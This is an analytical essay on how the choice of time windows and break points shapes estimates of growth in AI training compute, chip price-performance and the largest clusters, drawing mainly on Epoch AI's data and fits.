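This version of the single-trend explanation omits the drop. If the doubling time had only lengthened from 3.7 to 4.5 months, the trend would have reached about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by February 2022. That is 20 times higher than the later fit and above the large-scale line, which ends at 6 × 10²³. The slowdown is also uncertain, since the intervals around the two doubling times overlap almost completely.

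"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" favors the two-trend explanation. It argues that this explanation better accounts for the period after 2017, when, as Lyzhov had found, the largest training runs fell far behind OpenAI's line. It also suggests that a sharp break in funding explains the large-scale models. The doubling times for regular-scale models, 4.5 months before AlphaZero and 4.2 after it, appear to support this view.

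But dividing the models into two groups does not remove the drop. The regular-scale line still falls fivefold in December 2017, so its pooled doubling time is again 5.7 months, longer than the 4.5 and 4.2 months on either side of the drop. The large-scale line falls 30-fold, and its doubling time lengthens from 3.0 to 8.7 months. The slowdown that the two-trend explanation was supposed to resolve remains, mostly within the large-scale group.

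Sevilla and colleagues write that either the longer time period or the separation of large-scale models is enough to explain why their result differs from OpenAI's. The longer period is enough, since it raises the doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months with every model included. Separating the large-scale models without changing the years raises it only to 4.5 months, which closes about half the gap in growth rate. Over the whole period, the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without the large-scale models. Anyone who doubts that the Large-Scale Era exists can therefore still accept the six-month figure.

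The claim that two trends better predict the years after 2017 is weaker than it sounds, because the authors chose the large-scale models after seeing the data up to 2022. The later models therefore helped to define the category. A real prediction would have needed a rule for classifying models as large-scale that was fixed in 2017.

The argument from funding relies on rough cost estimates: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. Carey had estimated only about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. If the higher figure is right, DeepMind spent an extraordinary amount on AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaStar cost less and GPT-3 less still. That pattern fits a few exceptional projects at least as well as a lasting move to bigger budgets.

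The large-scale trend also depends heavily on how one counts the compute of the Go-playing systems. The trend line reaches 3 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2017 based on seven models, including AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Besides its low figure for AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On those figures, AlphaZero used less compute than the first AlphaGo, and the early large-scale models no longer show a three-month doubling time.

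Dividing the estimates for these three systems by 200, about the ratio between OpenAI's and Epoch's figures for AlphaGo Zero, would also change the pooled fit. If the 31 models were spread evenly from AlexNet to AlphaZero, the doubling time for OpenAI's years would lengthen from 3.7 to about 4.9 months. The drop in December 2017 would shrink from 20-fold to about threefold.

So three systems from one company may account for most of the difference between 3.7 and 5.7 months. The 2022 data are too sparse to show whether these systems belonged to a second trend or were isolated projects within a single trend, but they would have this effect in either case.

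### Did deep learning start in 2010 or 2012?

Most histories date the deep learning boom to 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Sevilla and colleagues start their deep learning era in 2010, but also report results for a 2012 start.

| Years fitted | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2–31.3 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6–25.0 |
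| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0–6.2 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.7 |

The choice barely matters for the modern rate because it affects only seven models, and those lie fairly close to the line fitted to the later models alone. For the same reason, the compute data are little help in deciding when the era began. The authors saw no obvious jump in the transition and based their case for 2010 on the history of the field.

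They argue that AlexNet's famous features all had precedents. Neural networks at least as large existed in the early 2000s. By 2010 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues had built networks with up to nine hidden layers (the processing layers between input and output), compared with AlexNet's eight. Researchers had proposed graphics chips for large-scale machine learning in 2005 and were training image-recognition networks on them by 2006. In 2009 one group used graphics chips for a network with 100 million parameters.

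AlexNet's margin of victory was not unique either. Cireşan's networks had already greatly improved the recognition of handwritten digits, and a 2010 language model by Tomáš Mikolov and his colleagues had outperformed all competing models on a test using text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Speech recognition provides a further argument. Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton organised a workshop on applying deep learning to speech in 2009. By early 2012, months before the ImageNet contest that September, the leading speech recognition laboratories broadly agreed that deep learning would bring major advances.

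The evidence shows convincingly that deep learning did not begin with AlexNet. It gives weaker support for choosing 2010 in particular, since some of the precedents are from 2005, 2006 and 2009. Sevilla and colleagues also claim that training large models on graphics chips was already common by 2010, but according to OpenAI it was still uncommon before 2012. And a method can exist for years before it changes how much compute researchers use. Dating that change requires comparing many possible break points, but Sevilla and colleagues tried only two.

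## How can one tell where an era begins?

An analyst can compare many break points by trying each date in turn, fitting a trend that may change there, and keeping the date with the best fit. This broken trend always fits at least as well as an unbroken one, even if growth never changed, because it has more freedom to follow the scatter. A better fit is therefore evidence of an era boundary only if the improvement is too large for that extra freedom to explain. Epoch AI looked for such an improvement in its May 2024 update, which used 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, while the 2022 study had only 98.

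### Four shapes for the trend

In the formulas below, C is training compute, t is time and τ is the date of the break. The hyperbola can take several forms, and the table gives a standard one.

| Shape | Formula | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | log₁₀C = a + bt | Compute grows at one constant rate |
| Kink | log₁₀C = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) | The growth rate changes from b to b + c, but the line stays connected |
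| Discontinuity | The kink formula, plus a jump of d from τ onward | The line jumps to a new level, and the growth rate may change too |
| Hyperbola | C = A ÷ (T − t)ᵏ | The growth rate keeps rising and becomes infinite at date T |

A kink and a discontinuity can give very different forecasts. Suppose compute drops once and then grows as fast as before. A discontinuity can fit the drop without changing the growth rate, but a kink can only change the growth rate, so it spreads the loss over all the later years as slower growth.

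The hyperbola is a candidate because compute grew faster after 2010 than before, which might mean that growth accelerates gradually instead of in steps. The curve's doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before T, the date at which the curve becomes infinite. No real quantity can become infinite, so at best the hyperbola describes the data for a limited period.

### Scoring the shapes

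The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) weighs the quality of a fit against the number of parameters. For a least-squares fit it is, apart from a constant,

BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n),

where n is the number of models and k the number of parameters. Lower is better. With 96 models, roughly the number that Epoch's published scores imply for one of its frontier samples, an extra parameter costs 4.6 points. It has to cut the mean squared error by about 5% to pay for itself. If two shapes seemed equally likely beforehand, a 10-point difference means odds of roughly 150 to 1 for the one with the lower score, provided that the errors are independent.

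In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the models into ten groups, fits the shape to nine of them and measures its errors on the tenth. The analyst repeats this for each group and averages the squared errors. The method has no explicit penalty for complexity, but a shape that merely follows the scatter tends to do badly on the models left out of the fit.

For the kink and the discontinuity, Epoch AI chose the break date with the lowest BIC, keeping at least ten models on each side. It then repeated the comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

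### A break at the frontier, but not among notable models

For notable models, a single exponential growing 4.1× a year had the best BIC. The hyperbola scored 2.7 points worse, the kink 6.2 and the discontinuity 9.5. Their mean squared errors in cross-validation were nearly equal, between 3.24 and 3.28.

Errors of that size mean a typical notable model lies 1.8 OOMs from the line, a factor of about 60. A moderate change in growth would be hard to see in so much scatter. The best-fitting kink, in December 2018, was an acceleration to 5.55× a year, with a 90% interval from 3.9× to more than 100,000×. Epoch AI therefore says it cannot rule out an acceleration.

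Frontier models typically lie within a factor of about seven of their trend line. For these models, both broken trends have a much better BIC than the unbroken one, and the hyperbola does far worse. The estimated rate of recent growth depends on the shape of the break and on whether the sample includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| AlphaGo Master and Zero | Shape | Break | Yearly growth since the break (90% interval) | BIC improvement | Cross-validation error (single exponential) |
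|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Kink | January 2018 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 38 | 0.63 (0.74) |
| Included | Discontinuity | June 2018 | 4.4× (3.7–5.3) | 44 | 0.60 (0.74) |
| Excluded | Kink | January 2018 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 21 | 0.51 (0.53) |
| Excluded | Discontinuity | August 2018 | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) | 19 | 0.54 (0.53) |

The unbroken line grows at 5.3× a year with or without the two systems. Epoch AI prefers the kinked fit that excludes them, which puts recent growth at 4.2× a year. Under that fit, growth before 2018 would have been about 6× a year if models were spread evenly over time. The choice among the four fits greatly affects a forecast. Over five years, 3.3× a year compounds to about 400-fold growth and 4.8× to about 2,600-fold.

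Epoch left out the two AlphaGo systems for two reasons. They are unusual examples of machine learning, since most of their compute went to generating data from simulated games, and such large outliers distort growth on both sides of a break. With both systems in the sample, the interval for the date of the break runs from December 2016 to January 2018, close to when they appeared. Without them, it widens to October 2016 to August 2019.

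The AlphaGo systems may affect the estimate of recent growth less than Epoch AI suggests. Its text describes a kink (3.3× recent growth) as the best fit when they are included, but in its table a discontinuity (4.4×) has a BIC 6 points better. With the best-scoring shape for each sample, excluding the AlphaGo systems lowers the estimate only from 4.4× to 4.2×.

Later revisions to the compute estimates have largely settled the matter. Epoch AI's 2025 model table gives much lower figures for both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. On these figures, AlphaGo Zero ranked fifth by compute among notable models at its release and AlphaGo Master ranked tenth, so neither would change a fitted trend line much.

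Yet the same table shows a period of slow growth. The largest training run grew about threefold in three years, from 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for Google's translation system in September 2016 to 2.2 × 10²² FLOP for Megatron-BERT, an Nvidia language model, in September 2019. The translation figure includes OpenAI's guessed factor of 32, but starting from the next-largest model of 2016 still gives only tenfold growth in 34 months. Then AlphaStar used five times as much compute as Megatron-BERT, and by May 2020 GPT-3 had used 14 times as much. This looks like a slowdown followed by a burst, which would take two breaks to describe, but Epoch's candidates allow only one.

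### An earlier test with a different frontier

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) had already found a slowdown in an earlier version of Epoch's data. Lohn kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and a kinked line fit them better than a straight one, by 32 BIC points.

This rule makes the sample very sensitive to a single record. If AlphaGo Zero used 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, as OpenAI's figures imply, later models needed at least a tenth of that, 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, to qualify. That would exclude BERT and GPT-2, two of the best-known language models of the next 16 months. The threshold would also stay flat until a model broke the record, so the slow growth after 2017 could come partly from the rule. A top-ten rule is less sensitive because an outlier takes up only one of the ten places.

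Lohn thought rising costs and diminishing returns had probably caused the slowdown, and noted that the wait for each new GPT model had roughly doubled, from 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Lohn considered it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to continue the 2010s trend.

### How searching for a date weakens the evidence

Besides BIC, Epoch AI reports a chi-squared test of each shape against the unbroken line. For notable models, the kink has a p-value of 0.011. Under the usual interpretation, if growth had never changed, chance alone would improve the fit at least this much about 1% of the time.

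The usual interpretation of a test for a break assumes that the analyst chose the break date in advance. Epoch searched for the date in a dataset whose 333 models allowed more than 300 possible break points. More fundamentally, the usual theory also fails because the break date is a meaningless parameter if there is no break.

In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews published significance thresholds for tests that search for the date of a break, and in 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the theory to several breaks. If one coefficient may change at any date in the middle 70% of the sample, the test statistic has to exceed about 8.8, instead of 3.84, to be significant at the 5% level. An ordinary table gives 8.8 a p-value of 0.003, so a search through data with no break will produce an apparent p-value of 0.003 or lower about one time in twenty. Data with a time trend need somewhat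 different thresholds, but those are also higher than 3.84.

However, the search over dates cannot account for the frontier result. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink has a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Fewer than 100 dates were tried, so multiplying the p-value by 100 gives a cautious upper limit of about 1 in 70,000.

Both the p-value and the BIC also assume that each model is independent evidence, but models in a running top-ten list are not independent. A model enters the list only if it is larger than the tenth-largest model so far, so earlier entries determine which later ones count. The list can also count nearly the same training run several times. In Epoch AI's 2025 table, Google's PaLM and three models built on it all qualify as frontier models in 2022, with compute figures within 10% of one another.

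By a rough calculation, correlation between the errors of neighbouring models could remove most of the kink's advantage. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink improves the fit by about 35 BIC points and incurs a penalty of about 14, for a net advantage of 21. If the correlation is 0.5, the 96 models carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. The improvement then shrinks to about 12 points but the penalty only to about 10, which leaves almost no advantage. With a correlation of 0.3, about 7 points would remain. Epoch AI gives no estimate of the correlation.

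The published p-values and BIC scores are consistent only if Epoch penalized the kink for three extra parameters and the discontinuity for four, but a kink needs only two, a new slope and a date. The third may let the amount of scatter differ before and after the break. If so, part of the improvement in BIC could reflect a change in scatter rather than a change in growth.

That would help explain why cross-validation supports the kink much less strongly than BIC does. With the AlphaGo systems excluded, a BIC difference of 21 implies odds of about 35,000 to 1 for the kink. On the same data, the kink lowers the cross-validation error by only 4%, and the discontinuity raises it slightly. When Epoch AI found a similar conflict in a fit to Google DeepMind's largest models, it kept the single exponential.

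The bootstrap results are weaker evidence than they appear. Both broken trends beat the unbroken one in every frontier sample. But for notable models, the kink won in 42% of samples even though it scored 6 points worse on the real data. Bootstrap samples contain repeated models, and a flexible shape can fit the resulting clusters. Epoch also varied the length of the frontier list from 5 to 20 models and found a discontinuity each time, but those lists overlap heavily and, judging by their scores, seem to include the AlphaGo systems.

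Frontier growth probably did slow in the late 2010s, because the AlphaGo systems and the search for a date cannot fully explain the result. The slowdown's size and date are much less certain, and it may have been a temporary pause.

### What could have caused the breaks?

A break in a trend is easier to believe when something that should change growth happened at the same time. The usual explanation for faster growth after about 2010 is the move to graphics chips. But switching to a better kind of chip raises compute only once, so it would produce a sudden jump, or a few years of faster growth while researchers switched. Lasting growth needs something that keeps increasing, such as the number of chips in each training run.

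Epoch AI tentatively explains the slowdown around 2018 with a "compute overhang". In this explanation, experiments had until then used much less computing power than developers could already get. Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small but fast-growing clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed.

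The revised compute estimates fit this account fairly well. The largest run reached two-thirds of 10²² FLOP in September 2016, but no run passed 10²² until September 2019. The rapid growth over the following eight months fits less well, unless several developers got past the obstacle at about the same time.

### Language models caught up

The break in language models is simpler to explain, because they were catching up with the frontier until about 2020. A single exponential at 9.5× a year has the best BIC for all notable language models since June 2017, but for the ten largest at any time, a break in June 2020 improves the BIC by about 15 points. Adding that break also lowers the cross-validation error by 18%, so it has better support on that test than the break at the frontier as a whole.

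A trend fitted with a kink, where the slope changes without a jump, gives growth of 5.0× a year in the training compute of the largest language models after mid-2020 (90% interval 3.1× to 7.3×). A fit with a discontinuity, which allows a jump, has almost the same BIC but gives 6.7× a year, or about four times as much growth over five years. Epoch AI recommends 5× but accepts that the evidence is consistent with up to 7×.

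The compute figures in Epoch AI's 2025 table show that the GPT series, which Lohn used as evidence of a slowdown, was catching up with the frontier. Compute grew more than 700× a year from GPT-1 to GPT-2, about 50× a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and 4.5× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is close to the general frontier rate. The longer waits between GPT models are therefore weak evidence that the frontier was slowing.

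### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Another way to check an era is to ask what drove growth within it. Epoch AI, for example, fitted separate trends to the components of training compute for frontier models since 2018.

| Component | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
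| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× measured directly for training compute, because developers disclose different details for different models. For the models with all three details, the product grows 4.3× a year.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with start years from 2017 to 2019. The results barely changed, except that chip speed grew 1.6× a year from 2017 and 1.4× from 2018. The breakdown is therefore fairly robust for the period after the slowdown. Testing the overhang explanation would require the same breakdown for the years before 2017, when the number of chips per run should have grown much faster if the explanation is right.

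Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5× a year, while compute has grown 5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about 78% of the growth in compute. An era driven by spending can end when budgets stop rising, or when buyers can no longer turn money into chips quickly.

In a newsletter article using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that delays would be a growing obstacle. A developer can rent up to $30 million of computing power almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of it takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year, and new chip factories take four to five years. Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of a company's total stock of chips first. Training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years if companies gave them a larger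 share of that stock.

### Did a new era begin in 2025?

Epoch AI's trends page, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 5× a year since 2020, based on language models that ranked among the five largest. That estimate could easily miss a recent slowdown. If growth had stopped in January 2025 and models were spread evenly over time, a line fitted from January 2020 to November 2026 would still show growth of 3.8× a year. If growth had only halved, measured in orders of magnitude a year, the line would show 4.3×, which is inside Epoch's 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

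The largest known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which links to data from July 2026. But in the 2025 table, an earlier record also stood for 14 months, from the release of Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023 until Grok 3 passed it with seven times as much compute.

Missing data make the present lull hard to interpret. Epoch AI's 2025 table has no entries for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4. Epoch AI's separate list of very large models gives Claude Opus 4 a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based partly on comparison with other companies' models. An estimate made this way is weak evidence of whether a new model has left the trend. Epoch AI expects speculative estimates to be right only within a factor of 30, which is more than two years of growth at 5× a year.

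That table does not yet include enough recent models for a formal test. It has only five from 2025 that ranked among the ten largest at release, and Epoch's break search required ten on each side of a break.

GPT-5 is the clearest sign of a change. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Each earlier whole-numbered version had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Another hundredfold increase would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer.

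Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in how developers allocate compute. They once used most of it for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and only about 1% as much for post-training, which refines the model's behaviour. From around September 2024, developers found ways to make much better use of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods could match earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI faced strong competition and lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale, so it used a smaller model.

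Post-training compute can grow rapidly without much effect on total training compute, but only for a short time. Suppose pre-training stays at 100 units of compute while post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch cites as one estimate. After eight months, post-training also uses 100 units, but the total has only doubled. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Epoch therefore doubted that post-training could keep growing at this pace for much more than a year, and expected training compute to return to its old trend. If that happens, 2025 will look like a temporary dip, and a trend line fitted with a kink there would wrongly show a lasting slowdown.

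Where an era begins also depends on how training compute is defined. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The runs with the most compute also no longer reliably produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs kept growing at about 5× a year.

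Reinforcement learning again raises the accounting problem seen with AlphaGo, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, which can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo systems partly because most of their compute went into generating data, and that reason could increasingly apply to ordinary frontier models. Epoch AI also asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data.

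Hardware supply gives no indication that growth had to stop. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. If developers used the whole site for one run and kept making runs 1.4× longer each year, training compute could grow 4.6× a year. Compute spending is also growing, by 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, according to articles listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

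Total chip production could limit how fast AI developers' computing capacity grows. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total production once that share is much larger, perhaps within a few years.

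Run length could impose a limit at about the same time. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains that very long runs are outperformed by runs that start later, with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI later estimated that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months. If frontier runs keep getting 1.4× longer each year, they will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

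Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that training runs will last no longer than a year and gives March 2029 as the central date for reaching that limit. It estimates that growth in training compute would then fall from 4.8× to 3.2× a year if developers did not add chips any faster. Because the forecast specifies the next kink's cause, approximate date and size before the data arrive, a test of it would need much less correction for having searched the data for a break. However, with the present scatter of about a third of an order of magnitude, and about eight frontier language models a year with usable compute estimates, an analyst would need about three years of data after the break to distinguish 3.2× from 4.8×.

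## Which years should a hardware trend be fitted to?

"Hardware growth" can mean four different things: the speed of one chip, in FLOP/s; price-performance, the speed that a dollar buys; the size of the largest cluster, a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task; or total installed capacity, the combined speed of all the AI chips in use. Two equations connect them:

cluster speed = number of chips × speed per chip

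new capacity = money spent × price-performance

Companies can buy more chips much faster than engineers can improve them, and company budgets can change within months. A window of years that suits chip trends may therefore be a poor choice for trends in clusters or installed capacity.

### Chip speed and price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) merges two existing lists of GPUs and fits trends to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It measures speed in 32-bit arithmetic. The brackets give 95% intervals.

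| GPUs fitted | Number | Price-performance doubles every | Speed doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 2.31 years (2.14–2.51) |
| Used in notable AI papers | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 2.00 years (1.69–2.43) |
| Best available each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 2.69 years (2.40–3.30) |

They considered a doubling time of 2.5 years the best estimate of underlying progress in price-performance. The faster rate for chips used in AI papers may only mean that laboratories bought better chips over time.

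The fit starts in 2006 because older data are not comparable, not because growth changed that year. Graphics chips could not do general-purpose computing until about 2005. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list 15 older entries, only one of which had a published FLOP/s figure.

Starting the fit later gives almost the same answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. The chips' 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years (90% interval 2.1 to 2.6) and their price-performance every 2.1 years (1.6 to 2.9). Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found the same 2.3-year doubling time for 16-bit speed.

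The choice of chips makes more difference. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also goes back to the mid-2000s but covers only Nvidia's data-centre models. It gives doubling times of 1.69 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.44 years for 16-bit. For 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more in scientific computing than in AI, the doubling time is between 2.06 and 3.79 years.

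Epoch AI's newest price-performance estimate uses a much shorter window, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Over that period, the performance bought by the average dollar rose 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval: 1.4 to 2.3). Progress has not necessarily sped up since the 2022 study, because the new estimate weights each chip by its sales and so changes when buyers switch chips, even if no chip gets better or cheaper. It also counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which overstates their price-performance relative to Nvidia's.

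Growth within the three years was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales. An analyst who had stopped in mid-2024 would have reported a doubling time of 12 years. The window contains essentially one change of generation, so the 1.7-year figure depends heavily on how good Blackwell was.

A longer comparison gives the same doubling time, but it includes a large gain that chip designers can make only once. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016, or one doubling every 1.7 years. The one-time gain came from adding tensor cores, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, which the P100 lacked.

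### Is a new number format part of the trend?

AI models tolerate imprecise arithmetic. A chip that stores each number in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 can fit more arithmetic units into the same area and move less data. Since about 2016, chip designers have combined these shorter formats with tensor cores. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the average performance gains over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip were about 5× for a shortened 32-bit format, 8× for 16-bit, 13× for 8-bit and 18× for 4-bit. On Nvidia's H100, the gain was about 15× for 16-bit and 30× for 8-bit.

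Epoch AI equated the average gains with three to nine years of ordinary progress, but at one doubling every 2.3 years, they equal five to ten years.

A gain of this size can make a fitted trend much steeper. In a window of T years, a jump of d OOMs at a fraction u of the way through adds 6u(1 − u)d ÷ T to the fitted slope. Suppose chip speed doubles every 2.3 years for 13 years, with one eightfold jump in the middle when users switch to 16-bit tensor arithmetic. A straight line through all the data gives a doubling time of 1.3 years. Extrapolating that line for another five years gives 15-fold growth, while the underlying rate gives 4.5-fold.

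Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, holds that GPUs become 25 times faster every five years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* objects that the law mixes number formats from 16 bits down to 4, which makes progress look almost twice as fast as the paper's own estimate. The paper considers it implausible that formats will keep shrinking this way, and only two more halvings are possible after 4 bits.

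The argument for treating the jumps as part of the trend is that they recur. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which AI developers try less precise arithmetic, chip designers build support for it, and developers then try something even less precise. Designers are also looking for other improvements. A forecast that assumed no further jumps would have been too low in each of these cycles.

Still, using fewer bits explains only part of the gain. Halving the number of bits should roughly double the speed, so in an eightfold gain from 16-bit tensor arithmetic, one doubling comes from shorter numbers and the other two come from tensor cores and other design changes. Epoch AI's newest price-performance measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. This removes the first doubling but leaves the other two, so the P100 comparison still includes a jump.

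The safest course is to fit the trend within one format, treat past switches as discontinuities, and add any future jumps as a separate assumption. The forecaster then has to state how many more jumps to expect, whereas a slope fitted across formats implies that they will continue indefinitely. Developers adopt formats gradually, so an analyst looking at data on training runs could mistake a jump for a new era. Widespread adoption took three to four years in past cycles, according to a newsletter from Epoch AI.

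### How far back should a chip trend go?

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing back to calculation by hand and found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. A fit that starts before the war therefore averages the trends of two different technologies.

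Fits that start after it also give different doubling times. Epoch AI's survey of earlier work lists a 2001 version of Nordhaus's study with a doubling time of 1.6 years for instructions per second per dollar. For a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, it lists 1.7 years on a similar measure but 2.3 years for FLOP/s per dollar, a difference that comes from the choice of measure alone.

Growth also slowed in the mid-2000s. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra wrote that computing per dollar had doubled roughly every one to two years until then, but only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Cotra assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years for the period around 2025, as a compromise between the two eras. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu later found nearly the same doubling time in their GPU data, though only for 32-bit arithmetic.

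Energy efficiency has a similar history. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues (2011) found that the number of computations per unit of electricity had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. Koomey later estimated a doubling time of more than two and a half years for the period after 2000. By then, smaller transistors no longer needed proportionally less power. Over a decade, doubling every 1.6 years gives a 76-fold gain, compared with 14-fold for doubling every 2.6 years.

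The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved at a rate close to that of the slower, more recent era. Epoch AI found that their 32-bit speed per watt doubled every 3.0 years between 2010 and 2023 (90% interval: 2.7 to 3.3), compared with every 2.7 years for GPUs in general. A forecaster who included data from the 1950s to narrow the interval would be more confident about a rate that ended decades ago. For both cost and energy, the older data are more useful for judging how often such rates change than for estimating the current rate.

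### The largest clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has a dataset of about 500 AI clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Its main trend is fitted to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they started. The speed of these systems in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5× a year (90% interval: 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. Chip speed grew faster in these systems than in the market as a whole, probably because the owners of leading clusters buy the best chips available.

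The speed of the leading machine grew more slowly than the fitted trend of 2.5× a year. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 much faster chips. Pilz and colleagues put the increase in speed at over 50-fold, or about 1.9× a year. At 2.5× a year, it would have been about 285-fold. (A footnote in their paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip count implies 3.5 × 10¹⁸.) The two rates differ because Summit was far above the fitted line, and the rest of the top ten had a lot of catching up to do.

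Pilz and colleagues found several large machines from 2017 and 2018 well above the trend, but left them out of the fit because their data collection only goes back to 2019. They say that including earlier machines would probably lower the growth in chip numbers. They could not tell whether these machines were the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset is missing others. The early machines were also used mainly for scientific research, so they may not be comparable with clusters built to train large AI models.

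If they are not comparable, fitting company and public systems separately is a better remedy than choosing a later start date, and the paper's ownership data allow this. The leading company systems grew 2.7× a year and public ones 1.9×, a difference that compounds to almost ninefold over the study period. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40% to 80%. Companies now build most of the largest clusters, so their own growth rate is the better guide to the next one, even though the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

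A much shorter series begins in August 2024, around the launch of Colossus, when data centres planned during the AI investment boom began to open. Epoch AI fitted a line to the computing capacity of the largest single site and got the growth rate mentioned earlier, 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months. The table behind the fit has nine record-setting observations, although the number given in the text is ten. Capacity rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents (a unit based on the speed of one Nvidia H100) in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026.

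Nine points over 21 months are too few to show that growth has sped up since Pilz and colleagues' study. To test the effect of measurement error, Epoch AI randomly varied the sites' capacities and opening dates a thousand times. The middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, which includes the longer study's 2.5×. Epoch calls this an illustrative range rather than a true confidence interval. The range accounts for errors in the data, but not for the chance that construction was unusually busy during these 21 months.

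Epoch AI's list of planned sites shows how easily the rate could change. The largest site known to Epoch AI (2026) had 1.5 million H100 equivalents by November 2026. Epoch expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre, until the second half of 2027, when several giant sites are due to open in quick succession.

| Record measured from August 2024 to | Largest site (H100 equivalents) | Average yearly growth |
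|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 760,000 | 3.5× |
| September 2027, if it stays at the November 2026 level | 1.5 million | 2.5× |
| January 2028, if planned sites open on time | 3.7 million | 3.1× |

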